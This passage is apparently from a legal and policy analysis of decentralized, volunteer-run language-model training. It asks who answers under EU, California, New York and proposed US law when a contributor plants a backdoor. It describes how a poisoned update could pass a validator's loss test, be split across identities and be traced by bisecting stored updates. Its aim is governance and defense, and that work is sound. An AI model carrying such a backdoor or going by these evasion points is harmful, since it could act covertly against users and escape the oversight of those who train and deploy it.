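This test works poorly for backdoors, because adding one to a finished model takes very little compute. It can also leave no existing provider if the organizer dissolves. Suppose a company completes 80% of a run, publishes the partly trained model and dissolves, and its former contributors do the remaining 20%. They have added 20 ÷ 80 = 25% to the original compute, which is less than a third, so the test treats the dissolved company as the only provider. The Commission could still decide that the change was significant, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

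California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a fixed amount of compute instead. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have made it a new one. That is over 60 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B, so volunteers could have changed a model a great deal without reaching the threshold.

### Developers in California and New York

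SB 53, which California adopted, applies to "frontier developers", defined as persons who have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks, and only they can be fined under the law.

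Under SB 53's revenue test, an organizer with hardly any income could direct a frontier training run without risking a fine. At Cruz's rental price, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need at least $350 million worth of hardware time, but the contributors would pay for it. Their revenue does not count toward the organizer's unless one controls the other.

New York's RAISE Act originally applied above $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Amendments replaced this threshold with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

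New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated in New York, and defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained one, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. If thousands of people each train the same model for a while, it is unclear which of them "has trained" it. The state's Department of Financial Services might be able to settle this, since the law gives it broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

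Even a developer who clearly falls under SB 53 might not have to report a backdoor. Unauthorized changes to the weights count as a critical safety incident only if they lead to death or injury. A contributor's changes also might not count as unauthorized, because contributors have permission to change the weights, at least in the way the organizer intended.

### Enforcement and pending bills

The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a whistleblower channel, which a worried contributor might be able to use. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*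 (2026).

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. It also summarizes an open letter complaining that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Outsiders can follow an open training run, which makes such declarations easier to check. But a request for information must be addressed to someone, and a network of anonymous contributors is much harder to contact than OpenAI or Anthropic.

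The United States has no federal law of this kind. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three proposals in Congress as of December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, which is hard to do with a volunteer run that has no offices. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.
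- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A run that lets anyone download the current model has in effect released it before training is finished, so approval would have to come before the run starts.
- **The revised FRONTIER Act** would set no binding federal safety standards. Like the MONITOR Act, it relies on independent organizations to test models, and these could test an open model without the organizer's help.

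### Three kinds of run

The table applies these rules to a company with approved contributors, a foundation that steers a permissionless run through its code and validator, and a run with no organizer, though none exists yet.

| Task | Company, whitelisted run | Foundation, permissionless run | No organizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model | The company, before release | The foundation, or anyone with a copy | Anyone with a copy, but nobody has to |
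| Report an incident | The company | The foundation, if it counts as provider or developer | Nobody has a clear duty |
| Fix a backdoor | The company can retrain the model | The foundation can, but contributors may keep using the old version | Any participant can offer a repaired copy |
| Withdraw the weights | The company can stop new downloads | The foundation can ask hosts to remove them | Each host decides for itself |
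| Pay damages | The company or its insurer | The foundation, as far as its money goes | Any participants whom a court can identify and hold liable |

The company is in much the same legal position as one that trains in a single data center. It releases the model under its own name, so it is the provider under the AI Act. Its contracts can require contributors to keep records or to compensate it for deliberate sabotage, but they do not reduce what it owes to an injured outsider. A start-up may be unable to pay for serious harm.

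The foundation could not convincingly claim that it only publishes software and that the contributors train the model if it chose the text, selected the updates and released the result under its own name. Covenant AI did most of this for Covenant-72B and fits the Commission's description of a coordinator quite well. The foundation's claim would be stronger if an unrelated validator held the most stake and selected the updates. Responsibility can also pass to someone else during a project, but it would be odd to hold the people who restarted Covenant AI's subnets responsible for a model they had no part in training.

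A run without an organizer could start with an anonymous programmer who publishes the software and a list of training texts, then disappears. The contributors' computers would select updates by an automatic vote. Kryś and colleagues warn that such a network might have "no obvious point of accountability or intervention".

A company could still build the resulting model into a product and sell it in the EU, and it would be responsible for that product. But under the guidelines, the company becomes the provider of the model itself only if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market. Otherwise the original developer remains the provider, and in this case nobody can find an original developer. The Commission could close this gap by treating the first company that brings such a model into the EU as its provider.

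### What a contributor knows and risks

An honest contributor knows which text it received and what update it sent. In Covenant-72B, contributors could also download everyone else's updates, but they had no practical way to tell whether one contained a backdoor. A contributor is not a provider under the AI Act unless it publishes the model under its own name. In a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with 2,900 contributors, each would supply about 3 × 10²² FLOP, far below the SB 53 threshold.

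Injured people could still sue a contributor for negligence, but they would have to show that the contributor owed them a duty of care, acted carelessly and thereby caused the harm. A contributor who ran the official software on the assigned text has a good defense, while one who ignored warnings that an attacker had taken over their server has a weaker one. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that courts could use training compute as a sign that harm was foreseeable. This would expose the organizer of a large run, who knows the total compute, more than a contributor who supplied a small share of it.

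A deliberate poisoner would have little defense, but somebody would have to find them first. This may be possible if the organizer keeps every update. At Covenant-72B's settings, a compressed update takes up about 2 GB, and the run needed roughly 5,500 rounds:

5,500 rounds × 16.9 updates × 2 GB ≈ 186,000 GB

Storing 186 terabytes costs around $4,000 a month at ordinary cloud prices, which is very little for a project of this size. If someone later discovered a trigger, the organizer could search for its source:

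1. Rebuild the model as it was halfway through the run and test the trigger.
2. Repeat this with the half in which the backdoor appeared. About 13 tests narrow 5,500 rounds down to one.
3. Recompute that round and its neighbors, leaving out one contributor at a time, and see whose absence weakens the backdoor.

The search works best if one contributor planted the backdoor quickly. In the experiments by Biswas and colleagues, a backdoor spread for many rounds before it became visible, so the round where it first appears may not be the one where it was planted. An attacker could also divide the work among several identities. An honest contributor whose assigned text already contained poison would look just as guilty, unless the organizer repeated the training to see whether that text explains the update.

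Even a correct result identifies only a blockchain account. Investigators could follow the rewards to an exchange that knows its customers' names, but a careful attacker might never cash them in.

If nobody can identify who poisoned the model, a court might consider holding all the contributors liable. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired toward a third, and nobody could tell whose shot hit him. California's Supreme Court held both liable unless one could prove he hadn't caused the injury. The comparison fails for a training run because both hunters had been careless, while most contributors would have done nothing wrong.

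### Court decisions on decentralized organizations

Courts have already dealt with groups that claimed to have nobody in charge, including some decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). People who hold a DAO's tokens vote on its decisions, and software on a blockchain carries out the results.

In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO* (2023), a US regulator sued a DAO that ran an unlicensed trading platform. The regulator delivered the court papers through the DAO's help chat and online forum. A federal court in California accepted this method of delivery and treated the DAO as an unincorporated association. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, and the court ordered it to pay about $640,000.

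Other judges have considered whether a DAO's members are personally liable. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), customers had lost about $1.7 million after a hacker tricked a developer. The judge let them pursue the claim that the DAO was a general partnership, in which every partner is liable for the partnership's debts. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), the judge allowed a similar claim against three investment firms that had allegedly helped run a DAO, but dismissed the claim against a fourth firm because the plaintiff had not alleged that it was involved enough. Both rulings came early in the proceedings, when judges assume the plaintiff's account is true.

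Under US law, people form a partnership when they carry on a business for profit as co-owners. Sharing profits is evidence of a partnership, but receiving pay for work is not. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, report that 41% of a subnet's new tokens went to contributors, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's creator. Ordinary contributors with no vote look like paid workers, while the creator and the largest validators look more like partners because they also set the rules or decide whose work counts.

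Only a few people may control a given Bittensor subnet. In data up to February 2025, Lui and Sun found that in over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of the wallets held a majority of the stake. One person can own several wallets, so control may have been even more concentrated. The network has since changed how it values subnets, so these figures may be out of date.

The analogy with DAOs has limits. The customers in *Sarcuni* lost money they had entrusted to the DAO's software, but a model may harm a stranger years later, after someone else has changed it, and the run that produced it may no longer have any members or money. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a US appeals court decided that the government could not sanction certain blockchain programs as property, because nobody could own or change them. Abandoned weights differ in that anyone can modify a copy, but an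 authority that wanted to seize them would also struggle to find an owner.

### Lessons from open-source software

Open-source programmers usually release their work "as is", under a license that excludes liability. This may protect them against people who accept the license, but not against a bystander who never used the software.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for defects in that software. An injured person could therefore sue the maker of a commercial chatbot even if volunteers had trained its model.

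Some lawyers want the programmers themselves to bear more responsibility. The legal scholar Angela Walch argues in *In Code(rs) We Trust* (2019) that the leading developers of a blockchain have so much power over other people's money that the law should require them to act in those people's interest. England's Court of Appeal found a related claim against Bitcoin developers arguable in *Tulip Trading v. van der Laan* (2023), but the case ended without a trial. A common objection is that unpaid programmers would quit if they faced such duties. This objection is weaker for a foundation that selects every update, earns tokens from the training run and could stop it.

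The backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, shows how hard it is to identify a patient attacker. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years, became a maintainer, and added the backdoor in early 2024. An engineer found it because logins to his computer had slowed by about half a second, but nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

Programmers could read the XZ code and replace the bad version within days, but nobody can find a backdoor by reading a model's 72 billion parameters. Removing one contributor's update from a finished model is also much harder than deleting lines of code, because every later update depended on it. The organizer may have to go back to an earlier version and repeat the rest of the run, which would require the contributors to return.

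### Where to place the duties

Organizers are the obvious people to hold legally answerable, because they choose the text, design the checks and can keep the records that a later investigation would need. But placing duties on organizers gives projects a reason not to have one. Founders could stay anonymous or hand control to token holders before the model is finished. The DAO cases make this less attractive, since token holders may become liable themselves. Training without an organizer is also difficult in practice, as Covenant AI had to change the training settings twice during the run.

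Lawmakers could keep the duties light enough that organizers have little reason to hide. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does this for foundations that support open-source software for commercial use. These "stewards" must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities but do not face fines. A similar rule for training runs could require the organizer to store all updates and name a contact person. Without penalties, though, it would do little against an organizer who does not care about safety.

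Validators decide which updates enter the model, so they could have a duty to reject suspicious ones. But a backdoor may well pass Gauntlet's loss test, even if a validator applies it carefully. According to Lui and Sun, validators on Bittensor also earn more when their scores agree with the majority by stake, so one that rejected an update on its own suspicion could lose income. Liability for every missed backdoor would probably first drive away the validators who use their real names. A duty to keep records of their scores and explain rejections seems more reasonable.

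Sites that host model weights are few and easy to find, and they can remove a model within minutes. The EU's AI Act does not make them providers of the models that others upload. Under the Digital Services Act, they can become liable for illegal content they know about and leave online, though it is unclear whether a model with a backdoor is illegal content. Requiring hosts to test every model in advance would be very expensive and would miss most hidden triggers. Removing a model after a warning costs little, but contributors to a training run that anyone can join already have copies and can share them directly.

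The remaining candidates are deployers, the companies that put the model to use. They know what it will do in their product, can check an agent's commands before they run, and are more likely than a group of volunteers to have insurance. But they cannot see how the training went, so some would be liable for harm from a backdoor that no reasonable test would have found. They could respond by avoiding models without good records, which would give organizers a reason to keep such records. Duties on deployers would still work if a training run had no organizer, but they would not help against someone who downloads the weights and misuses them in private.
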